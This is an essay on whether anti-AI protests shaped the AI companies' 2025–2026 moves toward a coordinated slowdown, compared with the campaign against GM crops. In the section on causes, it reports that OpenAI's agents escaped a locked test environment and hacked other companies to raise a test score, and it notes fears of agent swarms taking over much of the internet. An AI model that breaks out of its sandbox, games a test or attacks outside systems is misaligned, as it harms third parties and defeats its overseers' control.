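Work on GM crops continued outside Europe. Lheureux and Menrad noted that trials were increasing in the United States and many countries in Asia, Africa and South America, and that China had built up the largest plant biotechnology research capacity outside the United States. Farmers worldwide grew 58.7 million hectares of GM crops in 2002, but Spain, Europe's main grower, had only about 25,000 hectares of GM maize. In 2012, BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science division from Germany to North Carolina. DW's *Giving in?*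 (2012) reported that a BASF board member said it made no business sense to keep investing in crops meant only for Europe.

Some work on genetically modified crops seems to have stopped rather than moved to other companies. According to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture in the late 1990s, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman argues that the industry's structure was a primary reason for the movement's success. Seed companies depended on farmers, food manufacturers and supermarkets, any of which could refuse the product. An AI company, however, can use a dangerous model in its own research without selling it.

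Protesters against GM crops also needed less from governments than protesters against AI do. Nobody could sell a new GM crop in Europe without approval, so a few governments could stop it by withholding their consent. American AI companies generally don't need permission to train a model, so protesters have to persuade legislators to pass a new law. Data centres do need permits, so they resemble GM fields more closely than AI companies' offices do.

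The greatest difference between opposing GM crops and opposing AI is what counts as success. Europeans who didn't want to grow or eat GM crops mostly got their way, no matter how much GM maize Americans planted. But if AI could kill everyone, people in San Francisco gain little from stopping work there if the same work moves to Beijing.

### What AI companies said and did

The AI companies' public positions changed a lot between September 2025 and November 2026, and protests took place throughout. Few of the main events obliged any company to do anything:

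| Date | Event | Obligation on companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | None |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis says he would favour a pause if everybody joined | None |
| February | Anthropic narrows its promise to pause alone, and over 300 people march in London | A voluntary promise becomes weaker |
| March | Nearly 200 people rally outside Anthropic | None |
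| April | Anthropic reveals how well its Mythos model can hack | None |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated slowdown | None |
| 12 June | The US government restricts Anthropic's two best models | Binding, but lifted within three weeks |
| 11 July | Hundreds march past three AI companies in San Francisco | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents hacked other companies | None |
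| Late July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | None |
| September | Amodei proposes slowing AI development | Anthropic volunteers to admit outside evaluators |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitments |
| 19 November | Protesters block Anthropic's doors | None |
| 30 November | Amodei delays a training run and proposes new laws | A voluntary delay by one company |

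At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing, to give regulators and society time to catch up. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long wanted an AI equivalent of CERN, the international physics laboratory, where the best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

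Four months earlier, Michaël Trazzi had held a hunger strike outside Hassabis's London headquarters to get a similar statement from him. Hassabis's answer is weak evidence that the fast influenced him, because he was responding to a journalist's hypothetical question and drawing on an idea he had held for years. He also didn't make the promise Trazzi wanted. Wright thought the answer was easy to give because nobody expected the others to agree soon.

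The employees' letter in July was a stronger signal because so many people inside the companies signed it. It warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after publication, when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Thezvi stressed that it asked the US government to help create the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. That made it easier to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, wrote that he didn't know whether AI would ever need slowing but that failing to plan for it would be negligent.

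Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. A count reproduced by thezvi found 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its employees listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). Protest may have raised the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, which protesters had paid most attention to, but Anthropic's lead could equally be explained by the fact that it has always attracted people who worry about AI.

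In a September essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down soon. He set out three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would need government support, partly because competitors that agree to slow down could be breaking competition law. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei in public, but their support isn't binding.

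On 29 September, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement covers several competitors at once, as the protesters wanted, and auditors could eventually help to verify a slowdown. But it doesn't require any company to slow down, and a company that breaks its commitments mostly risks embarrassment.

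The waiting period that Amodei proposed on 30 November would slow every frontier company's use of new models to build their successors if Congress adopted it. Altman and Brockman voiced similar concerns that day, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted the longer wait on its own.

The government's June order on Anthropic's two best models was binding, but it applied to only one company and lasted less than three weeks, so it was not the common rule that protesters had asked for.

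### What caused the shift

Security incidents are the most popular explanation. Axios wrote that a series of "jarring technical disclosures", beginning with Mythos in April, had triggered the calls for government to step in. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

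The dates suggest that the incident sped up a change that had already begun. OpenAI disclosed the incident only about a week before the employees published their letter. The organisers had probably started before the disclosure, because they had to agree on wording, which Altman said OpenAI helped to shape, and then find over a thousand people willing to sign. Anthropic called for a slowdown almost seven weeks before the disclosure, and Hassabis made his remark six months before it.

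Amodei's other reason, faster AI progress, fits the dates better. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Anthropic gave a similar reason in June. The employees' letter is mostly about how AI could soon do AI research by itself, and it doesn't mention any incident. People who saw these changes from inside a company had good reason to worry, whether or not anyone was protesting outside.

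Pressure from employees may also have played a part, but it can't be the main explanation at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed the letter themselves. Nor does it explain Musk's support for Amodei, since thezvi noted that staff at Musk's company were conspicuously missing from the signatories. It is more plausible at Google and Meta, where senior researchers signed but the companies did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in endorsing the letter when it came out.

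The companies had commercial reasons both for and against making these statements. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a warning that its technology was powerful enough to frighten its makers may not have hurt it with investors. But Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and a real slowdown could damage those hopes. Commercial interest probably explains what the statements proposed better than it explains their timing. Nearly all of them asked for rules that would also bind competitors, and few required the company making them to give up anything immediately.

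This leaves protest, and the best case for its influence is at Anthropic. In March, protesters asked Amodei to commit publicly to a pause, and Anthropic's statement in June came close to what Stop the AI Race was demanding. Protesters had also kept the idea of a pause in the news before company leaders took it up. However, the protesters and Anthropic's researchers were watching the same technology improve, so they may well have seen the same danger and proposed the same remedy independently.

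The people who changed their position have mostly credited events other than protests. Altman cited the breach, and Amodei cited both the breach and faster progress. thezvi collected comments from eight of the letter's signatories, who wrote about competition, weak safety methods and the speed of progress, but not about protests. Some of the letter's opponents did link it to protesters, but only to dismiss it. They accused the signatories of joining forces with people who oppose data centres.

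The leaders' silence about protests is only weak evidence that protests didn't matter, because a chief executive who credited a protest would invite more of them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that protests made an important difference. She expects company leaders to keep quiet 80% of the time if protests mattered and 95% of the time if they didn't. The leaders' silence should then lower her estimate only to about 17%.

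Anthropic's decision in February to narrow its promise to pause alone is better evidence against the protesters. It came less than six months after a man's 30-day hunger strike outside the company's offices, and in the same month as the London march. If protests had much power over Anthropic, their effect would probably have been visible then. One could reply that the protests were still small, or that Anthropic would have weakened the policy even more without them. But protesters who take credit for what happened in June also have to explain why they didn't prevent the February change.

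The protests probably made a small contribution at most. They may have helped make a pause seem normal to discuss, so company leaders had less to fear from mentioning it. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but it would look much the same if the protests had done nothing.

### Whether obstruction did anything that marches did not

Even if protest deserves some credit, obstruction deserves less. Trazzi's fast, the March rally and the July march best match the companies' later statements, and all three were lawful. In its early blockades of OpenAI, Stop AI demanded a permanent ban on AGI, which no leading company has come close to supporting. The students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington building in August 2026 had other aims.

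The November blockade came too late to have influenced the employees' letter, Amodei's September essay or the White House Accord. It took place 11 days before Amodei announced the training delay and his proposals for new laws. But he had already argued for slowing down in September, and Anthropic had planned to start the training run in November, so the company was probably discussing a delay before the blockade.

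Obstruction could still have helped indirectly. Blockades may make marchers look moderate and so make it easier for a company to talk to them. But blockades may also put off employees who would otherwise have signed a letter. Both effects could have happened at once, and the record of 2025 and 2026 is not enough to tell them apart.

Researchers could learn more by surveying AI company employees and legislators' staff shortly before and after a blockade, and doing the same around a march of similar size. They could ask about support for particular rules as well as opinions of the protesters. They would have to repeat this several times, because a single blockade might fall in the same week as a hacking incident or a share sale. The November blockade fell on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, which was good for publicity but would have made the blockade's effect on opinions almost impossible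 to measure.
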